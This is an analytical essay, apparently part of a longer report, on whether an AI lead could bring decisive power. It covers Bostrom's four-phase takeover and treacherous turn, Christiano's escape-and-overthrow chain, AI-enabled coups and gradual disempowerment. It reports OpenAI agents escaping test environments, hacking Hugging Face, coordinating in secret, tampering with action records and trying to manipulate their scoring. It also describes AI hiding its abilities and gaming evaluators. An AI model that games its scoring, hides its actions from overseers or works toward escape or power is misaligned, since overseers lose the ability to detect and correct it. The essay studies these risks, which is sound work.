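In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a faster takeoff makes such a lead more likely. The first country to develop an important military technology has usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. A takeoff of months or years could have either outcome, and most of the forecasts in the previous section are in that range.

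The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not lead to world domination. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons not to use them for conquest. Bostrom discusses this case and argues that an AI might not share the caution or the internal disagreements that restrain human organisations. That may be true, but an AI would still face physical limits, as the United States did with its shortage of bombs.

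Bostrom describes four phases through which an AI could come to dominate. First, people build an AI that can help with AI research. Then it becomes better at this research than they are and improves itself rapidly. Next, it prepares in secret, hiding its abilities while it gathers money, computing power and influence. Finally, it acts openly once it is too strong for anyone to stop. The AI doesn't need every ability at the start, because one that is very good at improving itself can acquire others, such as hacking, strategy and persuasion.

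In the third phase, the AI has to secretly prepare what it needs for an open attack in the fourth. In Bostrom's example, it attacks with tiny weapons that it has secretly manufactured and spread around the world. No such technology exists, so the AI would have to invent it, test it and produce it in quantity without anyone noticing. If that took years, others would have time to catch up or find out.

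A visible lead also provokes resistance. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this could attack first or threaten to. The leading state would need to survive these responses as well as win the research race.

### From thinking to power

An actor with better AI could use it in at least six ways, and they depend on slow physical work to very different degrees.

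| Channel | What a lead could provide | How far slow physical work limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Other people's data, money and machines | Very little, though owners can unplug machines |
| Persuasion | Allies, votes and obedient staff | Very little, but trust takes time |
| Money | Almost anything that is for sale | Little when earning it, much more when spending it on new buildings or chips |
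| Research | Better designs and methods | Very little in mathematics and software, heavily in biology and materials |
| Weapons | Force, or the threat of it | Heavily, unless the actor takes over existing weapons |
| Robots and industry | Production without human workers | Almost completely |

Physical limits can also favour an attacker. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. A lead in biology might therefore let someone do terrible damage long before it protected anyone. Being able to do such damage isn't enough to rule others, but it can be used to threaten them.

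Some gains in defence also help everyone. Chan and colleagues note that progress could make relations between rivals more stable in fields where defence has the advantage over attack. Even generally superhuman AI might do little to speed up technological progress if experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation remain slow.

Rose Hadshar, in an interview that Qureshi published, describes three ways power could become extremely concentrated: deliberate power grabs, shifts in wealth, and damage to people's ability to understand what is going on. She thinks the most likely path involves some of each. They can work together. For example, someone who has made a fortune can pay for persuasion, and confused opponents are slower to organise against a power grab.

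### Mythos Preview: a head start in cybersecurity

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to release it to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

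The UK government's tests supported part of this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. But the network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The test therefore doesn't show whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

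Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in turning known flaws into working attacks, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. It is less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Participating companies reported far more flaws after its release, but they were also spending far more to look for them. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

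Anthropic gained the power to decide who could use the model first. It chose eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, which gave them all a head start in fixing their systems. Anthropic also discussed the model's abilities in attack and defence with US officials, so the government learned about them early.

For a time, Anthropic probably had the means to break into many computers. But it used the model for defence, which steadily reduced this advantage, because nobody, including Anthropic, can exploit a flaw once developers have fixed it and users have installed the update. An actor seeking domination would have kept the flaws secret. The case is good evidence that a company can acquire a dangerous capability before governments do, but much weaker evidence of what the company could achieve by using it aggressively.

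The lead was also short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and was two to three months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's analysis. By late October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Because a fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw, even a model from a developer behind the leader can be useful against defenders who take weeks to install updates.

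### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

The second case could have given the companies involved more power, although much of it is still secret. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

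The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer standards that the US government chose for their resistance to quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected algorithms. Outsiders don't know whether the findings break those algorithms or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them. The findings are separate from Anthropic's published work on lattice cryptography, which concerns theoretical weaknesses in two of the newer algorithms.

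If the findings led to a practical way to break encryption, whoever had it could read other people's secrets, but would also need copies of their encrypted messages. Intelligence agencies collect such messages on a large scale, while AI companies mostly don't. The same discovery could therefore give a government much more power than it gives the company that made it. The US government also learned of the weaknesses before the public did and advised the companies on what to disclose and when.

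Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that nobody can count on being the only one to know about them. But the companies have not published exact dates, so their discoveries could have been days or months apart. They also point out in their statement that American companies are not the only ones doing this research.

Switching to newer encryption is slow. The National Security Agency urged an immediate move and warned that adversaries were already collecting data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). New encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem before almost anyone else, brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. A separate joint statement reported no "immediate and widespread threat", according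 to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). If the weakness had been easier to exploit, even a lead of a few months could have mattered a great deal.

### Christiano's chain of events

In both of these cases, people decided how to use what AI had found. Christiano's scenario from November 2026 is about AI systems that act for themselves. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises it as a chain of events that could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, though Christiano stresses that the timing is highly uncertain:

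1. A large group of AI agents gains effective control of the company that built them.
2. The agents copy themselves to computers outside the company.
3. Billions of superhuman copies take control of infrastructure that depends on the internet.
4. They overthrow the US government.

There is already some evidence for a weak form of the first step. Chan and colleagues recount that in the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Controlling a company would take much more, including control over its chips, its money and the people who could shut the agents down. Taking control gets easier as people do less of the research, because they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to recognise them. Tests may not help much because, according to Christiano, AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an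 evaluator wants.

Copying a model out of the company looks feasible if security is as weak as Christiano thinks. The agents would then need chips to run on. If one leading developer's chips can run millions of AI researchers, billions of copies would need perhaps a thousand times as much capacity. Efficiency gains could make up the difference, but this would take more than six years at the past rate of about threefold a year, or seven or eight months at ten times that pace. The scenario therefore depends on an intelligence explosion having already happened, or on the agents needing far fewer copies.

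Whether AI could take over infrastructure is harder to judge. Mythos Preview could attack a weakly defended network, and a superintelligence would be much better at it, but defenders have AI too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. It also quotes a critic who thinks attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. AI agents that took over infrastructure would still depend on power stations and repair crews, so shutting everything down would harm them too, and they would have to keep people working.

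The last step needs more than hacking, because a government's power rests largely on people who follow its orders. Christiano thinks the AI would find human allies. In a lecture covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he described AI systems that recruit supporters, play people with conflicting aims against each other and create confusion about who is responsible. If a government tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing dangerous AI or a government or company abusing its power. This is plausible, since people already disagree about such things without a superintelligence misleading them. But confusion can also work against the AI, for example if frightened officials disconnect everything.

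Christiano's estimates imply that superintelligence might not lead to a takeover. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three and the chance of a takeover at one in ten. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply that one follows in about 30 per cent of cases. The true figure is probably higher, because the takeover estimate allows for some slowing down and the superintelligence estimate doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his view that it is an urgent priority to find out whether such AI is three, six or twelve months away. A 10 per cent risk would justify that urgency even if each step leading to a takeover were less likely than he thinks.

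### Whether intelligence is enough

The main objection is that intelligence is only one source of power. The cleverest people rarely run countries. Presidents and generals are powerful because other people accept their authority, they control money and equipment, and their soldiers can physically hold a place. Genewein and colleagues also note that AI's means of acting on the world will matter greatly, as will legal limits on what it may do. An AI could design an excellent factory, for example, but someone would still have to provide land, machines and electricity before it produced anything.

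Those who worry about AI takeover reply that an actor that is intelligent enough can get whatever else it needs. It can buy resources with money it earns or steals, and it can win legitimacy by persuading people or by working through a leader who already has it. It can also build physical power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson calls this "self-built hard power", in which a group creates its own armed forces and economic strength until it can overthrow the existing government.

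Carl Shulman, who researches AI risk, drew a comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast with the very small bands of Spanish conquistadors who overthrew large empires with some advantage in weapons. Better technology was not enough by itself, because Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. But Cortés gained most of his army after he arrived, by exploiting divisions among people who knew the country far better than he did. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a small force can acquire what it lacks if other people are willing to join it.

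The reply is strongest if the actor has plenty of time. A ten-year lead might be enough to build factories, robots and an army. But Chinese models have never been more than 14 months behind since 2023, and chip factories alone take years to build. With so little time, an actor would have to rely mainly on what already exists, by renting chips, hacking machines, buying companies and persuading officials. Faster research removes this limit only if it also leads to much faster ways of building things.

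The same lead is therefore more useful to an actor that already has other kinds of power. A state with an army, a tax system and an intelligence service could use a new capability almost at once. A company has money and chips but little ability to use force. An escaped AI would start with only what it could steal, earn or persuade someone to give it.

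## Whether power would rest with AI systems, their owners or institutions

Even if a lead in AI gave its holder power over everyone else, the holder might not be an AI. When people say that AI could become the most powerful force in the world, they may have any of three outcomes in mind:

- AI systems act on aims of their own, and nobody can stop them.
- A few people rule everyone else through AI that obeys them.
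- States, companies and courts stay in charge and use AI as a tool.

These outcomes could look alike for years, because AI would be doing most of the skilled work in all of them.

### Who could stop it, and at what cost

One way to tell the outcomes apart is to ask who could stop the AI or give it a different aim, and what they would lose by doing so.

| Outcome | Who could stop or redirect the AI | Cost |
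|---|---|---|
| AI systems rule | Nobody | No price is high enough |
| A few people rule | The people whom the AI obeys | Little for them, but everyone else would have to defeat the AI's owners |
| Institutions rule | Courts, voters, boards and regulators, through their usual procedures | Money and delay, at a level society can bear |

Stopping an AI system and redirecting it are separate abilities. A power company can cut the electricity to a data centre, but it can't make the AI running there work for somebody else. Even shutting a system down depends on someone noticing that something is wrong.

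People can lose much of their control over an AI system while keeping the legal authority to turn it off, because turning it off can become more damaging over time. Suppose a bank lets AI approve its loans. In the first year, the manager can turn the AI off and hand the work back to the staff. Ten years later, the staff who knew how to do the work have left, and turning the AI off would close the bank.

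### AI systems with aims of their own

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes two claims that support the view that power would rest with AI systems. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make an AI system kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for some of the same means. An AI with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess will both do better if they keep running, keep their present goals and acquire more resources. Either might therefore resist being switched off.

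This is also why the AI in Bostrom's four phases behaves well until it is too strong to stop. He calls the point where its behaviour changes the treacherous turn. If he is right, an AI's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it will behave well later.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, though, and developers influence which ones they get by training models on human writing and rewarding them for being helpful. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how well people would be treated by AI systems that vastly outnumber and out-think them, and about how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo expects that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want) within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially.

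The good behaviour of current AI systems can't settle who would hold power, because a treacherous AI would also seem well behaved. But this argument is hard to test because it rules out all good behaviour as evidence, so cases of bad behaviour are more informative.

The clearest case so far is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

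Cotra told Axios that even after the agents had found the answers, they kept coordinating, trying to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key, then try to find and replace the surveillance footage that could expose them.

This fits a weak form of instrumental convergence. Nobody gave the agents the aim of gaining access or hiding their tracks, but both were useful for getting a good score. The incident doesn't show that the agents had any aim beyond a good score, which is a much narrower aim than lasting power.

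OpenAI could easily have stopped the agents by shutting down the computers they ran on, so in that sense it was still in charge. But it didn't know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios reports OpenAI saying that its own staff had spotted agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May.

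The investigators had a similar problem. They had six days to read the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, so they relied heavily on AI, including an agent that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm it. If people can study AI systems only with those systems' help, whether they notice trouble depends partly on whether the systems are honest.

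Commentators disagree about what the incident means. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes one camp that sees an early machine civilisation, with its own institutions and members who sacrificed themselves for the group. The other sees an ordinary security failure, caused by poor isolation, exposed passwords and an irresponsible test. A security failure explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Cotra considers better isolation alone a "losing battle", because in six months agents with the same motives will be much better at finding holes.

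### A few people with obedient AI

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to obey. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. They describe three ways this might happen:

- A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into AI that armies or governments then adopt.
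- A small group keeps the most capable AI for itself and uses it to plan, hack or develop weapons.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of helpers matters. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

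AI systems could also refuse to help, but copies of one model would tend to make the same choice. A thousand identical copies may therefore provide only one chance of an objection, whereas each of a thousand soldiers could object separately. How likely the model is to refuse depends on how its developer trained it, which gives the few people who control the training an influence that army recruiters have never had over soldiers.

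Chan and colleagues base their version on the more general premise that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They suggest that someone with secret access to leading systems could target key decision-makers with persuasion. They add that, in the longer run, automating the main functions of the state could mean fewer people need to go along with a seizure of power.

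The premise that power depends on out-thinking rivals is too strong as a description of the present. Judges don't usually out-think the companies they rule against. A court can stop a company with far better lawyers because banks, police officers and the company's own employees will follow the court's order. A more intelligent actor can defeat this kind of check only by fooling those people or doing without them. The premise is therefore most convincing when combined with the argument about replacing staff.

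A LessWrong reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the people behind such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. If it instead handed the country to the person who had asked for it, that would be evidence that alignment was working remarkably well.

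A small group that tries to seize power using AI could end up ruled by it instead, depending on how reliably the AI obeys. Better methods for making AI obedient would reduce the danger from AI with its own aims, but they would also make a coup safer for whoever attempts it. Guarding against both dangers would require AI that accepts correction from its legitimate operators but refuses to help any of them seize power. This is harder than training for plain obedience, because the AI has to judge which orders are legitimate.

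Rule by a few also requires that other people lack comparable AI. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve existing checks on power. Courts, opposition parties and newspapers are more likely to spot a plot if their systems are only a few months behind the best, but spotting it isn't enough if the plotters already control the army.

### Why institutions might keep control

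In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether powerful AI has to be an actor. He imagines "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a protein and another check the design. Improving AI is also a set of such tasks, so services could automate it without any single system improving itself or having long-term plans. People would get superhuman abilities in every field while still choosing the goals.

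Recursive self-improvement in late 2026 partly resembles this picture, since it takes place across a research system with many models, tests and people. But developers have built agents as well as services, because customers want AI that can work for days without asking for approval, and a company that approves every step will be slower than a rival that doesn't.

The July incident also poses a problem for Drexler's approach. OpenAI gave each agent a limited task and tried to keep it apart from the others, much as Drexler would advise, but they joined up anyway. To reduce this danger, Drexler proposes using systems with different designs, knowledge and tasks, which should find it harder to conspire. OpenAI's agents all came from one company and were working on similar tests, so the incident is better evidence against relying on isolation than against using varied systems to check each other.

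The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable, but doubt that capability alone will give it power. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, rather than when developers build it.
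2. Many steps lie between a new capability and its effects on society, and people can intervene at each one.
3. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in laws, organisations and people's habits.
4. AI can't remove those outside limits by improving its own design, so self-improvement won't produce superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Their example of how slowly organisations change is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, so it is partly about what institutions should do to stay in charge.

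The first step is the weakest, because outside limits can't slow AI down much if it is working in its developer's own data centre on problems that need nobody else's permission. AI companies use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, and Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders may not see how much research those systems are doing. In July, the harm came from a test inside OpenAI, before any decision to deploy.

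The third and fourth steps are more convincing for systems such as hospitals and power grids, where AI needs people's cooperation. An air traffic system that takes decades to adopt new technology is protected from reckless automation, but it is also slow to install better defences. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI isn't continuous with earlier technologies just because its effects arrive gradually at first. Slow adoption in 2026 is weak evidence of what will happen once AI can do the work of adoption itself.

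Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could test their view. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for power. An AI that could talk officials into giving up their authority would not need to overcome outside limits by force, because the people who maintain those limits would remove them.

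A third argument for institutions starts from the nature of intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and law, rather than from better individual brains. They reject the picture of one giant mind that improves itself.

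They see the same pattern inside current models. Their earlier work on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, found that the models produce something like a debate between several points of view as they work through a problem. When the researchers encouraged this, the models became more accurate on hard problems. The models learned to do this from being rewarded for correct answers, without being trained to debate.

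Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even larger numbers of AI agents. They argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, so they propose keeping that society in order through institutions in which AI systems check each other. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for bias, and a court's AI might review risk assessments made by the government's AI.

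But a group of many minds can still act together. States consist of millions of people who often disagree, yet some states have conquered continents. OpenAI's agents, also a group, used their numbers to get around the people in charge. Checks between AI systems work only if the systems have different loyalties and comparable abilities. If every department rents its AI from the same developer, a single hidden flaw or secret loyalty could disable all the checks at once.

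### Are companies and states already superhuman?

If intelligence is collective, then companies and states may already be superhuman, and people have lived alongside them for centuries. Evans and colleagues give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept records for a grain store. The record-keeping system was in practice more intelligent than the scribe, who did not understand what it did for the whole economy.

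In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi explain that no mind can take in everything that happens in a country, so institutions reduce it to summaries that people can act on. A baker can learn from the market price that wheat has become scarce without knowing about every failed harvest. Governments use censuses, official categories and opinion polls in a similar way.

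Organisations can also do many things at once and outlast their members. But they fall far short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define it. To qualify, an AI would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts (roughly a large company) who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would also have to work perhaps ten times faster than they do.

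Human organisations coordinate imperfectly, and the problem gets worse as they grow. Ten people form only 45 pairs, few enough for everyone to talk to everyone else, but 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs and need managers. Instructions lose some of their meaning at each level of management. If each of five levels passes on 90 per cent of what a leader intended, only 59 per cent reaches the bottom.

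People inside organisations also have interests of their own. Farrell and Shalizi recount that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took the crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The state had enormous power to act but could no longer tell what effect its actions had.

An organisation made of AI copies would avoid some of these problems. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI's memory as well as its code, so one copy's experience can become available to all the others. Human experts take decades to train, and much of what they know disappears when they retire.

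It could also be much bigger than any company. Chan and colleagues base their figure of millions of AI researchers on the roughly ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that OpenAI's chips can generate each day. In tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to one working day. Dividing the daily total by that number gives about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end is far above the tens of thousands in the definition of superintelligence.

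| Limit on human organisations | Would an organisation of AI copies share it? |
|---|---|
| New members take years to train | No, since developers can copy a trained system |
| Messages lose meaning as they pass between people | Much less, if copies can share memories directly |
| Members pursue their own careers and loyalties | Perhaps less, though copies with different tasks may come to want different things |
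| Summaries leave out important facts | Yes |
| Some goals have no common measure | Yes, if it has to serve many people |
| Everyone may make the same mistake | Yes, and more often, because copies think alike |

Some people expect AI to remove nearly all these limits. Farrell and Shalizi quote a proposal for a single, vast AI system that could do all of a bureaucracy's work. They reply that much of that work can't be reduced to maximising a number. An American job-creation agency in the 1930s, for example, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. More computing power doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other, because that is a political choice.

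They also expect old problems to return in new forms. Chinese officials already manipulate the statistics their superiors use to judge them. If the superiors switch to reports written by AI, the officials can manipulate the documents that the AI reads. Surveillance has a similar weakness, because a government that suppresses open dissent also loses the data it would need to predict the next revolt.

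These are good reasons to doubt that AI would make a government all-knowing or fair, but they are less reassuring about an AI with its own aims. Public agencies find trade-offs hard because they have to answer to people who want different things. An AI that cared about one thing and answered to nobody would not have to balance job creation against relief. It would still have blind spots, but these need not keep it from gaining power, since empires with blind spots conquered much of the world.

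Living alongside powerful institutions is also a weaker precedent for living alongside powerful AI systems than it first seems. Companies and states have done terrible things, but they have been restrained partly by the people in them, who can leak documents, strike, resign or refuse to shoot. A company made of AI copies would have the legal rights and money of an ordinary company but wouldn't depend on people in the same way.

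### Losing control without a seizure

Institutions might also stay in place while people lose their influence over them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where nobody stages a coup and no AI has to plan a takeover. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
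2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in these roles, and competition pushes companies and states to use it.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have less to bargain with.
4. Losses in one area make the others worse. People who earn less, for example, have less influence over politics, which then does less to protect their incomes.

Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on their taxes. AI could put every government in this position, with revenue from data centres instead of oil. It could also replace the police and soldiers whom even oil states still need.

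If a country relied on AI for much of its income and its defences, its people could still legally stop or redirect the AI, because they would have the vote and might own the companies. But they would lose more by doing so each year. A country that switched off its AI would lose that income and those defences while its rivals kept theirs. This situation would be easy to mistake for institutional control, because courts and parliaments would still meet.

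It isn't clear, however, why people would let themselves lose their power. Each step is a choice, and voters who saw their incomes fall could demand a share of the profits while they still had influence. If AI systems were loyal to their users, everyone could have a capable adviser to warn them and help them organise. Pensioners in many democracies have kept a great deal of political power even though employers no longer need their labour.

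But pensioners live in societies where almost everyone works or expects to, and they vote alongside relatives who have the same interest in pensions. It is uncertain how long voting rights would protect people if nobody's work mattered to the state. Loyal AI advisers would help most with problems that one person can solve. An adviser might correctly tell a citizen that refusing to use AI would lose them their job and change nothing, and millions of people could follow the same sound advice and together produce a result none of them wanted.

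The argument is therefore strongest where countries or companies compete and can't trust each other to hold back. It is weaker within a single well-run democracy, which can tax AI companies and share the proceeds. It also depends on AI replacing people in almost all work. If institutions still needed even a tenth of the population for essential work, those workers could strike, though they might bargain only for themselves.

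### How takeoff speed affects who holds power

A fast takeoff makes it harder for anyone to correct AI systems with bad aims. If progress ran at ten times the old pace, a company board that met monthly would face ten months' worth of progress between meetings. AI would also do most of the work on its own successors, and Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" that process by passing on their aims. In a slow takeoff, developers would have more time to learn from incidents like the one in July. The July agents' behaviour was visible because they clumsily left 70,000 messages behind, and later agents' behaviour may be harder to detect.

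A fast takeoff could help a small group seize power in some ways and hinder it in others. Exclusive access to the best AI would be more valuable, because rivals a few months behind would have much weaker AI. But there would be little time to build robots or automate an army, so plotters would have to rely on hacking, persuasion and existing weapons. In a slow takeoff, a government could automate its forces openly, through ordinary budgets and for ordinary reasons, and a later leader could use them to seize power. The risk of a coup could therefore peak years after AI has taken over AI research.

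Institutions have the best chance of keeping power if takeoff is slow or uneven. Chan and colleagues point out that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. The external limits on AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also work best when takeoff is slow, because organisations can decide how to use one generation of AI before the next arrives.

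However, gradual disempowerment would also occur most naturally in a slow takeoff. In the earlier example, AI's output triples every year, and its share of all output rises from about 1 per cent to 4, 10, 25, 50 and then 75 per cent. If switching AI off meant losing that share, a country could do it easily at the start. Three years later, the country would lose a quarter of its output, roughly as much as the United States lost in the Great Depression. The loss could be smaller if people could return to their old jobs, or much larger if electricity, food and medicine depended on AI.

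## Whether institutions can set the pace

If institutions are more likely to keep power in a slow takeoff, it matters whether they can slow one down. In 2026 governments and companies tried to influence the pace, mostly in small ways. That year, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argue that such tools don't exist yet, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

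### What a government can count

Governments that want to influence the pace of AI tend to start with hardware, because it is easier to track and control than algorithms. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories. The data centres that use them fill industrial sites and can draw as much electricity as a city, so officials can find them, count them and cut off their power. An algorithm may be a few pages of code or an idea in a researcher's head, and it can cross a border unnoticed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports three American bills on chip controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

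Better algorithms make any fixed limit on hardware less effective over time. Suppose a law bans training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then two years later a company can train a model as capable as a banned one with a ninth of the compute. If progress were ten times faster, efficiency would triple ten times in a single year, a gain of about 59,000-fold.

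A cap on the compute that a company uses for research would hold up better. In Jones's equation with AI labour and λ at 0.6, halving all research compute, including the chips that run the AI researchers, cuts the pace of progress by about a third. A twelve-month takeoff then lasts eighteen months. But r stays the same, so a loop that was accelerating still accelerates. To stretch the takeoff to ten years, the cap would have to cut research compute about 46-fold.

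If the cap covered only experiments, its effect would depend on how well labour can replace compute. Once AI has multiplied research labour a thousandfold, halving experiment compute cuts research effort by half if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but by only 2 per cent if it is 2. Anyone who cites experiments' heavy need for compute as a reason to doubt an explosion should therefore expect this kind of cap to work well.

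Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project prefers capping research compute to blocking models whose capabilities outrun their safety measures. Amodei's approach is closer to blocking. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he expects decisions about blocking to involve contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Counting chips is simpler, though inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing.

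### Washington and Beijing

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

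The withdrawal is the clearest evidence that a state can overrule a leading AI company. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) describes it as the government pulling Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. But unless such an order also covers internal use, a company can keep using a withdrawn model to build the next one. Early access before release doesn't prevent this either.

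Later American measures relied more on the companies. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

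China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative publication, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

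Neither statement slowed any Chinese project, and a government can worry about losing control of AI and still want to build it first. But the essay makes it harder to assume that Chinese leaders would dismiss any talk of limits. The two governments have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help build the trust needed for a larger agreement.

### Anthropic's six weeks

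Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

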